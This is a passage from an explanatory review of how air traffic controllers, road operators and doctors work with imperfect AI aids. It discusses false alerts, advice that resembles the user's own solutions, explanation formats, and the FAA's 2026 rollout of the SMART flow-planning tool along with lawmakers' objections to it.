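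An alert can also be unnecessary without being false, for instance when the controller is already dealing with the conflict. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in US en-route centres were a nuisance, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. It based these estimates on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded. This method can't show whether unnecessary alerts lead controllers to ignore real ones (the cry-wolf effect), because it could count a wrongly ignored alert as a nuisance.

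British controllers describe sorting good alerts from bad as part of their skill. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed work in two UK operations rooms and spoke to 12 controllers, as well as instructors at a training college. One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool pointed out "were never conflicts", and that the job required getting good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another, who thought a tool was right about 90% of the time, knew which situations called for caution. Controllers learn the tools' weak spots from experience and from colleagues, and teams use the same tools differently.

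Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an imperfect tool can be useful as long as controllers know where it fails. Their study is part of a project to develop AI agents for air traffic control. Controllers would need time to learn where such an agent fails, and a software update may make that knowledge out of date.

Weeding out false alerts can also lead controllers to miss real conflicts, and interviews can't measure how often this happens. Suppose that controllers using the tool in the first example dismiss 95% of its false alerts and 2% of its real ones. They then act on 970 real alerts and about 500 false ones. Two-thirds of their interventions are necessary, compared with 9% if they had acted on every alert, but the share of conflicts caught through alerts falls from 99% to 97%. To bring the total back to 99%, controllers would have to find at least 20 of the remaining 30 conflicts themselves.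 They would rarely learn that they had dismissed a real alert, because most conflicts end without a collision.

### When the aid fails

Simulator experiments can show what controllers miss, because the researchers know which conflicts are coming. In Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, experienced controllers managed simulated "Free Flight" traffic, a proposed arrangement in which pilots share responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. A reliable aid improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. In a second experiment, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. An aid can therefore make controllers worse at detecting the conflicts it gets wrong, even if it helps with the others.

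The type of error may matter too. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, compared an aid that missed conflicts with one that raised false alarms. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a fully reliable aid than with no aid. They did significantly worse with an imperfect aid than with the reliable one, and there was a weak tendency for misses to be more harmful than false alarms.

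Rein and colleagues give more exact figures from the 2010 journal version. One aid detected two-thirds of the conflicts and never raised a false alarm, but it gave certified controllers almost no advantage over working unaided (effect size 0.07). The other detected every conflict, but a quarter of its alerts were false. Controllers did better with it than unaided, with a medium effect size of 0.49. A plausible reason is that a controller can check a flagged pair of aircraft and dismiss a false alert, but gets no prompt to look when the aid misses a conflict. The second aid was also right more often overall (75% against 67%), which could explain some of the difference.

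An experiment with students in a flight simulator, also listed by Rein and colleagues, suggests the opposite. The warning system was right 60% of the time in both conditions. When it caught every problem but raised false alarms in 80% of the harmless cases, students did far worse than without it. When it missed 80% of the problems and raised no false alarms, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. The students were also doing other tasks, so constant false alarms would have kept interrupting them. A few false alarms may therefore do less harm than missed conflicts, but very frequent ones may do more.

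People seem to cope fairly well with errors in advice on how to resolve a conflict. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2016), in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, tested an aid that detected conflicts and proposed solutions. Their 24 participants trusted it less in periods when it was unreliable, but they depended on it just as much and performed no worse. In an earlier experiment by the same group, described by Woroch and colleagues, even the "unreliable" aid resolved the conflict without creating a new one 80% of the time, and people did better with it than with no aid. Neither result shows how people would perform with an aid that is usually wrong. Advice may also be easier to use safely than an alert system, because a person can check where a proposed heading would lead.

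Researchers have tried to find the level of accuracy at which an aid stops being useful. Rein and colleagues pooled 34 comparisons from 12 experiments, most of them outside air traffic control, and fitted the line

*d* = 7.11*r* − 4.64,

where *r* is the share of cases in which the aid is right and *d* is the gain over working without it, measured in standard deviations. The gain is zero when *r* is 65%, and below that the aid does harm. An earlier review of a similar set of studies had put the threshold at 70%.

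Neither figure is a safe standard for a control room. The confidence interval for the 65% runs from 39% to 72%, and only two of the 12 experiments found that an aid did harm. Those two experiments came from the same group and used similar tasks, and the threshold could not be calculated without them. Only one of the 12 involved air traffic control, and most participants were not experts. An experienced controller has less to gain from an aid than a novice, and could do worse with one that is right 80% of the time. The threshold is also based on the percentage of right answers, so the US probe is far above or far below it depending on how one counts harmless encounters.

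In any case, the threshold concerns augmentation, not synergy, since the experiments only compared people with and without an aid.

Controllers can also make better decisions with a tool while understanding the traffic less well. *Decision support automation research in the en route air traffic control environment* describes an FAA simulation in which 16 certified controllers worked with paper strips, with electronic strips that indicated conflicts, or with a conflict probe that let them try out solutions. More automation increased their workload and reduced their awareness of the situation, and data controllers looked less at the radar and more at the tool. Yet where expert observers saw a difference in performance, it favoured the more automated conditions. The risk is that controllers will know less about the traffic when the tool fails.

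### Poor advice under pressure

Checking advice takes time, so a poor tool should do the most harm when people are busy. Woroch and colleagues tested this with 16 FAA employees who had never managed traffic flow. In each scenario, they had four minutes to reroute five flights around a storm, choosing from six open routes for each flight. A tool recommended one route or three. Participants could look up the weather, congestion and delay on any other route, but each lookup took three seconds. They also had to handle messages and report overloaded sectors, eight times in a quiet scenario and 20 times in a busy one.

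When the tool was reliable and recommended a single route, it chose the best one for four of the five flights. When it was unreliable, it always chose the second or third best. Poor advice lowered participants' scores mainly in busy scenarios. In quiet ones, they had time to look for a better route.

Half of the participants had learned beforehand when to trust the tool, which used one of two algorithms that each worked well only for flights in one direction. This training made no difference in quiet scenarios, but in busy ones the trained group scored higher. They also reported relying on the tool more when it was good, while the untrained group relied on it about equally either way. The training helped people distinguish good advice from bad, which doctors, including radiologists, often fail to do. It worked because the tool's errors followed a simple rule that the researchers knew and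 could teach, but designers of a complex AI system may not know any such rule.

A single recommendation led to better scores than three when the tool was reliable, probably because comparing three routes takes time. The difference was not significant when the tool was unreliable. All these effects were small, with average scores between roughly 3,950 and 4,300 points. The study analysed the scenarios without a tool separately, so it doesn't establish whether poor advice was worse than none. Experienced traffic managers might respond differently, because they would need less help to recognise a bad route.

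### Good and bad suggestions for road ramps

Road operators face a similar problem when a computer suggests how to control traffic. Morar and Baber (2017), in *Joint human-automation decision making in road traffic management*, studied ramp metering, in which traffic lights on a slip road limit how many vehicles can join the main road. The computer aid suggested settings that were right either 25% or 81% of the time. According to the paper, people ignored the poor aid and tended to accept the good one even when it was wrong. Joint accuracy was between 87% and 96% in every condition, higher than that of either aid alone.

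Morar's doctoral thesis, *Coping with Unreliable Automation* (2018), gives the details. The participants were 23 undergraduates, not operators, and the analysis includes 19 of them. Each completed 128 trials. They had to check that all the panels on the screen referred to the same ramp and that the computer's suggestion suited the traffic there. Nobody told them how reliable the computer was or whether their answers were right.

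The students nevertheless adapted to the computer's reliability. Average accuracy was 90% with the poor aid and 94% with the good one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The typical participant gave the same answer as the computer in 25% of trials with the poor aid and 81% with the good one, exactly as often as the computer was right. People can also produce such a match without knowing which suggestions are right. In an experiment that Woroch and colleagues cite, some people agreed with an aid about as often as they had heard it was right. With yes-or-no questions and an aid that is right 80% of the time, this strategy gives the right answer only 68% of the time, compared with 80% for always following the aid. The students' high accuracy shows that they mostly agreed with the computer when it was right.

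Participants copied at most about a third of the good aid's wrong suggestions, so the claim that they followed it even when it was wrong needs qualifying. The aid was wrong in three of 16 trials (about 19%), but participants made errors in only 6% of trials, and some of those errors may not have come from copying the aid. They relied on it somewhat too much, but much less so than the radiologists who received wrong grades for mammograms.

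The experiment doesn't show synergy, because no group worked without the computer. The students were more accurate than either aid, but they might have been just as accurate on their own. In half of the trials, they answered before seeing the computer's suggestion, which comes close to an unaided test. The thesis found no difference in accuracy between these trials and those where the suggestion came first, although the 2017 paper reports that the order did affect performance. If the thesis is right, the suggestions probably added little. Having to give a reason for each answer didn't help, and it raised the typical decision time from 6 to 9.5 seconds. With the good aid, it also slightly lowered accuracy.

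An earlier experiment in the thesis tested 16 students and three traffic experts from a control centre in Grenoble. Participants had to accept the computer's suggestion only if it was right and all the panels showed the same ramp, as happened in one trial in four. The experts responded correctly in 97% to 100% of trials, but 13 of the students fell below 95%. When the suggestion was right but the panels showed different ramps, those 13 correctly rejected it in only about one trial in eight. They seem to have checked the computer's reasoning but not whether its data belonged to the right ramp. The error was so consistent that they may also have forgotten half of the instructions.

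The thesis's third experiment compared two screen layouts using 24 participants new to traffic management. They worked faster when the traffic data appeared directly on the map, but with that layout their accuracy depended on how reliable the computer's suggestions were.

### Cameras that look for crashes

Road control rooms also use AI to find incidents. Intertraffic's *Why traffic management will always need humans*, an opinion piece from a trade-fair organiser, describes software that spots stopped vehicles, queues and crashes on camera, suggests diversions and writes reports. The software appeals because a small team can't watch hundreds of cameras at once. The article argues that people remain essential in unusual situations, such as when a burst water main floods a junction during the school run. That is plausible, but the article gives no data on how often the software misses incidents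 or raises false alarms, or on how operators respond.

Those figures matter because real incidents are rare. Suppose a control room has 500 cameras and each produces one false alarm a day. The operators then receive a false alarm about every three minutes. If the cameras also capture 20 real incidents a day and the software detects 19, fewer than 4% of the alarms are real.

False alarms should be less of a problem in road traffic control than in air traffic control, because a road operator can usually check an alarm by glancing at the camera picture, while an air traffic controller has to judge where two aircraft will be several minutes later. But a road operator who has just dismissed 25 false alarms may dismiss the next alarm after too brief a look, and a stopped car in a live lane can be easy to miss.

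Controlled evidence is thin. Morar's experiments tested suggestions about traffic lights, mostly on students, so they are weak evidence of whether operators keep checking camera alarms over a long shift. A test comparing operators alone, software alone and the two together would be easier to run in road traffic control than in air traffic control, because recorded footage shows whether a crash happened. Researchers could replay the same hours of footage in each arm and compare missed incidents, false call-outs and response times. Operators with software would probably beat operators alone, since nobody can watch 500 screens. They would also beat the software alone, and so show synergy, only if the false alarms they correctly dismissed and any incidents they found themselves outweighed the real incidents they dismissed by mistake.

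## Explanations, and advice that resembles the user's own solution

Doctors and controllers reject some good advice and accept some bad advice. Designers often try to fix this by adding an explanation or by making the advice resemble what the user would have done. An advisory's *conformance* is how closely it matches the controller's own solution. Either remedy may affect how much people trust an AI, how often they follow it and how well they decide, but improving one of these does not guarantee improving the others.

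### A display of the safe options

The main experiments on conformance used a *solution space diagram*, which shows a controller where an aircraft can safely go. When the controller selects an aircraft, a ring appears around it. Direction from the centre represents heading, and distance from the centre represents speed. Coloured regions mark the combinations of heading and speed that would bring the aircraft too close to another one. If the line showing the aircraft's present heading and speed ends in a coloured region, the controller has to change the heading, speed or both to move the line out.

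The regions follow from the way the selected aircraft moves relative to the other one. If the two are at the same level and *d* nautical miles apart, they will lose separation when this relative motion points within an angle *α* of the other aircraft, where

sin *α* = 5/*d*.

These directions form a cone. Adding the other aircraft's velocity to every relative velocity in the cone gives the velocities that the selected aircraft must avoid.

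Suppose two aircraft fly at the same speed on paths that cross at right angles, and each is 40 nautical miles from the crossing point. They are 57 nautical miles apart, so *α* is about 5 degrees, and one of them must turn by just over 10 degrees, left or right, to stay clear. If the controller waits until each is 20 nautical miles from the crossing, the turn must be more than 20 degrees.

Like the Maastricht display, which uses the same geometry, the diagram doesn't recommend a solution. Zou and colleagues note that such displays support controllers well but often don't lead them to the most efficient solution. Researchers have therefore also used the diagram to show a computer's advisories.

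### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Researchers on MUFASA, a European project, wanted to know whether air traffic controllers would accept a machine that resolved conflicts exactly as they did. No software could imitate individual controllers well enough, so the researchers used recordings. In the experiment, described in *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first resolved conflicts by hand in a simulator. About three weeks later, they handled the same traffic with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advisories were replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and half were a colleague's different but workable solutions. The researchers had rotated the traffic and renamed the entry and exit points, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

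Controllers accepted 75.0% of the 256 advisories that copied their own solutions and 56.6% of those that copied a colleague's. They also responded faster to their own, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. Since they rejected a quarter of their own solutions, unfamiliarity can't be the only reason they rejected 43% of their colleagues'. More than half of those rejections might have happened even if the solutions had been their own.

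One possible reason is distrust of machines. Westin tested this with five controllers, who received some advisories labelled as a colleague's and others as the computer's. In questionnaires they slightly preferred the human adviser, but the label made no clear difference to what they did. With only five people, the test could easily have missed an effect.

The controllers' inconsistency is a better-supported explanation. Westin compared their solutions to repeated conflicts and found that they usually made the same broad choice, such as sending one aircraft behind the other, but varied in which way they turned it and by how much. A replay of a controller's solution from three weeks earlier may therefore differ from what they would do today.

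Traffic complexity affected acceptance about as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in complex traffic and 57.0% in simpler traffic, and Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advisories. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean that people are checking less. The experiment can't show whether resemblance makes bad advice harder to catch, because every advisory resolved the conflict. Westin warns that conformance could increase trust in a system regardless of how well it performs.

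### Personal, group and optimised advice

In a later project, MAHALO (2022), researchers tried to learn each controller's style with machine learning. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report that they recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and excluded two whose data contained errors. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that proposed a new heading for one of two conflicting aircraft.

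The controllers received three kinds of advisories. Personal advisories followed the controller's own habits, group advisories followed those of the controllers as a whole, and optimised advisories ignored habits and aimed for safe separation with little deviation from the flight path. The advisories also had three levels of transparency: a line showing the proposed heading, the line with a solution space diagram, or both with a written explanation that included the intended separation. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios.

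The researchers ended up building the personal models by hand, from patterns they found in each controller's solutions. Each controller had solved each conflict only six times, which was too little data to train a reliable machine-learning model. Even building the models by hand was difficult, because most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction they turned it and how far apart they kept the two.

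The table shows results by type of advisory. "Nudged" means controllers changed the proposed heading slightly before accepting it, and "adjusted" means they turned the aircraft the other way.

| Scenario | Acceptance | Agreement | Response time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised usually accepted unchanged; personal and group usually nudged | Highest for optimised | No significant difference | No significant difference |
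| Italy, B | No significant difference | Depended on transparency | No significant difference | Tended to be lowest for personal |
| Sweden, A | Personal usually accepted unchanged; optimised often nudged; group often nudged or adjusted | Lowest for group | Faster for personal than for group | No significant difference |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group usually accepted unchanged; optimised often nudged or adjusted | Lowest for optimised | No significant difference | No significant difference |

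No type of advisory was consistently best. In the first Italian scenario, controllers rated the optimised advisory as more like their own solution than the personal one, so the personal model can't have captured their habits well. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but only the Swedish results clearly support this.

In Italy, the optimised advisories came early and aimed to keep the aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart, while in Sweden they came later and aimed for more than 10. Controllers responded better when the intended separation was close to what they usually kept. In the second Italian scenario with full explanations, controllers whose habits were close to the optimised advisory typically left the separation unchanged, and the others changed it by a median of 2.6 nautical miles.

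Transparency had no significant overall effect, though the trend was negative. When an explanation states the intended separation, some controllers see that they would have chosen a different one. Westin and colleagues therefore argue that explanations should help people make an informed choice, which may mean rejecting the advice.

### Accepted advice and useful advice

Advice can improve a decision only where it differs from what the person would have done. Suppose controllers accept 75% of advisories that match their own solution and 57% of those that differ, as in MUFASA. If nine in ten advisories match, they accept 73% of all advisories, but these change only about 6% of their decisions. If half match, they accept 66%, and these change about 28%. A designer who measured success by acceptance would choose the first system, even though the second changes about five times as many decisions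 and so has more chances both to correct mistakes and to introduce them.

The harm from matching advice to the user's own solution depends on the task. An AI that always gave the doctor's own diagnosis could never correct an error. In air traffic control, several solutions may be equally good, so matching the controller's preference among them need not make the decision worse. Ignoring preferences can also create practical problems. According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, optimised solutions can look erratic to controllers and be hard to express in standard radio phrases.

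Westin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the software finds an efficient solution but lets each controller set some preferences, such as the separation margin. Its advice could still differ from the controller's own choice of which aircraft to move or when. In a thesis, Westin suggests that conformance may matter most when a tool is new and not yet accepted. Westin also notes that controllers often work in pairs and train to harmonise their methods, so advice tailored to one could be harder for the other to follow.

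### How to explain a diagnosis

In medicine, researchers have concentrated on explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting GPT-4's diagnoses to radiologists. Each of the 101 US participants diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. A control group worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

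| Format | AI's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% interval) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation itself was correct.

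Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, which Spitzer and colleagues attribute to radiologists spotting the AI's errors more easily. The last column supports this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists who saw almost no explanation followed wrong diagnoses about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. The reasoning group's advantage over them seems to come from following correct diagnoses slightly more often, and from GPT-4 itself being right in one more case out of 20 when it had to reason step by step.

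The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the AI's accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted statistically for whether the AI was right. But it had no significant advantage when they compared only cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format may have mattered most. Whatever the format, the AI alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so the experiment shows augmentation but not synergy.

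The list did surprisingly badly. It included the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases, but put it first in only 13. Most radiologists followed the first item even when it was wrong, although a list should remind them to consider other possibilities. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can seem complete, so radiologists stop looking for others. The AI was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and not always the same ones, so the exact rates may not hold for other cases.

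### Explanations of a biased model

Explanations also failed to protect clinicians in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that it involved 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states, and that about half of them saw explanations with the AI's predictions. The clinicians read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

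Diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with an ordinary AI model and explanations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). With a systematically biased model, it fell by 11.3 points. Explanations did not significantly reduce this harm, even though they showed that the model was using irrelevant information. One example was low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

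To benefit from such an explanation, a clinician has to notice what it highlights, realise that this is irrelevant to the diagnosis, and then disregard a prediction that may still look plausible. Clinicians in the experiment often did not complete all three steps, but the results do not show which step failed.

Smaller studies also suggest that the prediction helps more than the explanation. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It reached 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the AI, but this further gain could be due to chance.

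In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants received AI advice along with figures on the AI's performance, the contribution of each symptom, or similar examples. They detected 60% to 62% of infections with each of the three, compared with 10% when they used a standard clinical rule. Explaining the advice did not measurably improve detection compared with showing how well the AI performed.

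### Willingness and trust in the control room

Studies of explanations for controllers have mostly measured attitudes and workload. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. An algorithm proposed new paths for conflicting aircraft. In one condition, participants saw only the proposed paths and the instructions to give. In the other, a heat map also showed the alternatives the algorithm had tried, with safe areas in green and unsafe areas in red.

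With the heat map, participants were more willing to use the tool, and their brain activity indicated a slightly lower workload. They did not expect it to improve their work more than the plain version would. The researchers suggest that heat maps could lead to fewer errors and quicker decisions, but they did not measure either.

In interviews, the experts favoured the plain version. They worried that heat maps would clutter the screen, hide important information and take time to read, and thought they would be more useful in training and planning. Some participants, especially students, began to doubt their own solution when the algorithm proposed a different one. This doubt could help if the algorithm's solution was better, but it could also lead them to abandon a good plan.

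*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports that explanations helped controllers find specific faults. Controllers watched two AI agents direct simulated traffic. For each aircraft, the display marked the others that the agent treated as relevant, and one agent's display also showed its planned paths. Controllers noticed that the simpler agent treated one aircraft catching up with another as a concern, even though the closing speed was only 12 knots, or 1 nautical mile every 5 minutes.

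The more complex agent displayed its plans for all the aircraft involved, which one controller called "a lot to interpret". When an agent repeatedly acted too late, controllers trusted it less. Procter and colleagues conclude that transparency helps controllers judge whether to trust an agent but doesn't guarantee that they will trust it, since an agent can be safe and still fall short of their standards. The lower trust may have meant that the explanations worked. But the controllers only watched, so the study can't show whether they would have made better decisions.

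### Information that exposes wrong advice

To improve decisions, an explanation has to affect people differently depending on whether the advice is right or wrong. An explanation that makes all advice more persuasive helps only when the AI is usually right, as it was in the hotel-review experiment where explained advice beat the hybrid confirmation tree.

Showing people how uncertain the AI's advice is in a particular case has some of the best support, including the trial that gave doctors a traffic-light rating for each of ChatGPT's recommendations. But a bare probability is easy to misread, as the chest X-ray experiment showed, so a useful signal has to make clear whether the case needs another look.

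The evidence on showing alternatives is mixed. The list shown to radiologists gave them other diagnoses to consider but made them more likely to follow a wrong first choice. A heat map of safe and unsafe paths lets a controller check a specific question, such as whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right. That may be more useful than a ranking, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to better decisions.

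Reasons seem most useful when people can quickly check them against something they know. A controller can see that a 12-knot difference poses little immediate danger, but it is harder for a doctor to judge whether a highlighted area of an X-ray should have influenced a diagnosis. A reason can also discourage checking if it only looks authoritative, as citations seem to have done in the 2026 study of 46 doctors.

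### What controllers asked for

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops, held in 2023 and 2024, in which eight experienced instructors and three student controllers helped design an adaptive assistant. The assistant would take over routine tasks when the controller was busy, but not the task of keeping aircraft apart. Depending on its mode, it would leave tasks to the controller, suggest taking one over and wait for approval, or take one over unless the controller objected.

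The controllers wanted to see at all times who was responsible for each task, and to have a symbol on the radar screen beside anything the assistant had changed. They asked for about 5 minutes' notice before a change of mode, because it could affect their plans. They preferred a short message about what had changed and why, with more detail available on request, to constant explanations.

They also said they would not use an assistant that needed constant checking. That is reasonable for routine tasks, where checking could take as long as doing the work. But not checking advice on conflicts would be risky, because the controller couldn't catch the system's mistakes.

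An early design gave controllers 5 seconds to stop the assistant from taking over a task. In the last workshop, controllers called this much too short and suggested 10 or 15 seconds. They also wanted to be able to take a task back until the assistant had started it. Veyrié and colleagues present these as design requirements and did not test whether they improve performance. Only two controllers attended that workshop, but response times in MUFASA support their complaint. Controllers there took 6.9 seconds on average to reject an advisory, so a 5-second limit would often have expired before they objected.

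## AI that plans or directs traffic under human supervision

Staff who plan air traffic hours before departure have time to check an AI's plan, while a controller with 5 seconds to stop an automated assistant has almost none. The United States began using AI for this advance planning in September 2026. Researchers in Britain and Germany have built systems that direct aircraft themselves in simulations.

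### What SMART takes in and proposes

In June 2026 the FAA hired Air Space Intelligence, a software company, to change how it plans air traffic. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* puts the contract at $875 million over 12 years. The contract covers two linked systems. Flow Management Data and Services will supply the data for the FAA's Command Center in Virginia, which balances traffic across the country. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) uses those data to forecast congestion and suggest ways to avoid it.

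The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes the problem that the systems should solve. Information on weather, airport capacity and traffic sits in separate systems, so staff often work from several screens and spreadsheets and tend to react to bottlenecks after they form. When demand exceeds capacity for months, the FAA can order airlines to cut flights. In April it ordered airlines at Chicago O'Hare to cut 300 flights a day, according to Reuters.

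SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including airline schedules, weather, flight paths, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty. It uses these to predict where and when flights will exceed what the airspace or an airport can handle. It then recommends changes to departure times, routes or the order of arrivals, and updates its recommendations as conditions change.

Suppose a sector can normally take 40 flights an hour, but a storm forecast for 4 p.m. will reduce that to 25, and airlines have scheduled 38. A planner who learns this at noon can send some of the 13 excess flights around the storm and have others leave earlier or later, but a planner who learns it at 3:45 p.m. may only be able to hold flights on the ground or in the air.

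*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) explains that several groups of people review each recommendation. FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and forward recommendations to the Command Center. From there they go to individual control facilities, where local managers decide whether to carry them out. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

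Accounts differ slightly on who can decline a recommendation. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), reports that local controllers can, while Ryan says local management decides. The difference matters if a manager accepts a route that the controller handling the flight thinks is unwise.

### Why this is not separating aircraft

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy's description makes the software sound like a conflict detector. According to AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies*, Duffy said a controller would be able to resolve a conflict up to two hours before it happened, compared with 15 minutes now.

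Forecasts of individual conflicts are very uncertain two hours ahead. A 12-knot speed error puts a predicted position off by 3 nautical miles after 15 minutes and by 24 after two hours, which is nearly five times the minimum separation. A flight that takes off 10 minutes late and cruises at 480 knots will be about 80 nautical miles behind its predicted position. Software can flag two flights that might conflict, and a small early change may cause little disruption, but most such pairs would probably have passed safely without it.

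The same errors matter much less when predicting how many aircraft will enter a sector in a given hour. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 24 nautical miles in 3 minutes, so most flights would still arrive in the predicted hour. It is therefore realistic to forecast demand two hours ahead, even when the errors are too large to forecast separation.

Mistakes also have different consequences. A poor flow plan usually causes delay or wastes fuel, and controllers can still keep the aircraft apart. *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that SMART is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

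SMART could still affect safety indirectly. If it prevents a sector from becoming overcrowded, the controllers there have fewer conflicts to resolve. But the FAA also wants to use available airspace more fully. If SMART overestimates what a sector can handle and everyone accepts the plan, controllers will face more traffic than they should, and by then there may be little time to send flights elsewhere.

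### From Washington to the whole country

The FAA started using SMART on September 21 in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. Duffy said at the launch that the department would "slow roll" it and that travellers might not notice a change by Christmas. The FAA later added its control centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, and on November 10 it announced an expansion to all 22 US en-route centres.

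The FAA expanded the system 50 days after launch, sooner than some lawmakers had expected. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they wrote that they understood a 90-day evaluation would come before national deployment. Ninety days from the launch would have ended on December 20.

On November 10 the FAA credited SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights since its launch. The changes saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight, or 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons in total. That is fewer than four flights a day out of more than 45,000 nationwide, though SMART covered only a small part of US airspace for most of this time.

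The figures don't show how much of the saving is due to SMART. The FAA has not said what it compared the new routes with. If it compared them with the routes originally filed, the saving includes shortcuts that staff would have found without SMART. The averages also cover only rerouted flights, so they leave out recommendations that staff rejected and any delay that rerouting caused to other flights.

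The one example the FAA gave The Dallas Morning News has the same weakness. SMART recommended a shorter route for a cargo flight to Dallas-Fort Worth, but the agency did not identify the flight, so nobody outside it could check what would have happened otherwise. No comparison of staff working with and without SMART appears to have been published. The reported savings are therefore weak evidence even of augmentation.

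### Objections and replies

More than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA on October 9 to pause SMART until the agency had explained how it tested the software and trained staff. They had heard that some frontline workers learned of the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. They also warned that overworked staff tend to over-rely on automated recommendations.

This concern about automation bias is reasonable, but it applies mainly to the people who review SMART's plans, not to controllers separating aircraft. Several layers of review protect less than they seem to if each reviewer assumes that someone else has checked. Suppose three reviewers would each catch half of all bad recommendations. If they check independently, one bad recommendation in eight gets through, but if the second and third trust the first, half get through.

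The letter also asked how much weight staff should give the recommendations, whether they can override one that local managers have accepted, and whether the FAA records overrides. Such records could help show whether reviewers reject mostly poor recommendations or reject good and bad ones alike, although someone would still have to estimate what would have happened to the traffic under each plan.

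The lawmakers also asked whether SMART counts as "high-impact" AI. Federal policy puts traffic control systems in this category and requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and enough training for operators. The lawmakers asked for the written decision if the department had concluded that SMART was exempt.

Most Democrats on the House transportation committee then asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the FAA's safety work and the measures it uses to judge SMART. They feared that SMART might interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information" (Wilkinson, 2026, *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*). Hallucination is best known as a fault of language models, and the FAA describes SMART as predictive AI. The agency could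 settle how far the worry about hallucination applies by saying which models SMART uses, as requested in the October 9 letter.

Duffy answered that SMART is essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers will always control the airspace (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford called SMART "transformational" and said better tools would lead to better decisions. Virginia congressman Don Beyer, who had called for SMART's suspension on the day it launched, said a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). Beyer still signed the October 9 letter and called for independently verified testing.

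Keeping a person in charge addresses the fear that software will steer aircraft, but it doesn't remove the need for testing. A person who makes the final decision can still make a worse one after bad advice, even if they are free to ignore it, as doctors given wrong diagnoses by ChatGPT were.

Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on November 24. They said they had still received no substantive information showing that the FAA had properly validated SMART before expanding it, and they cited reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*.

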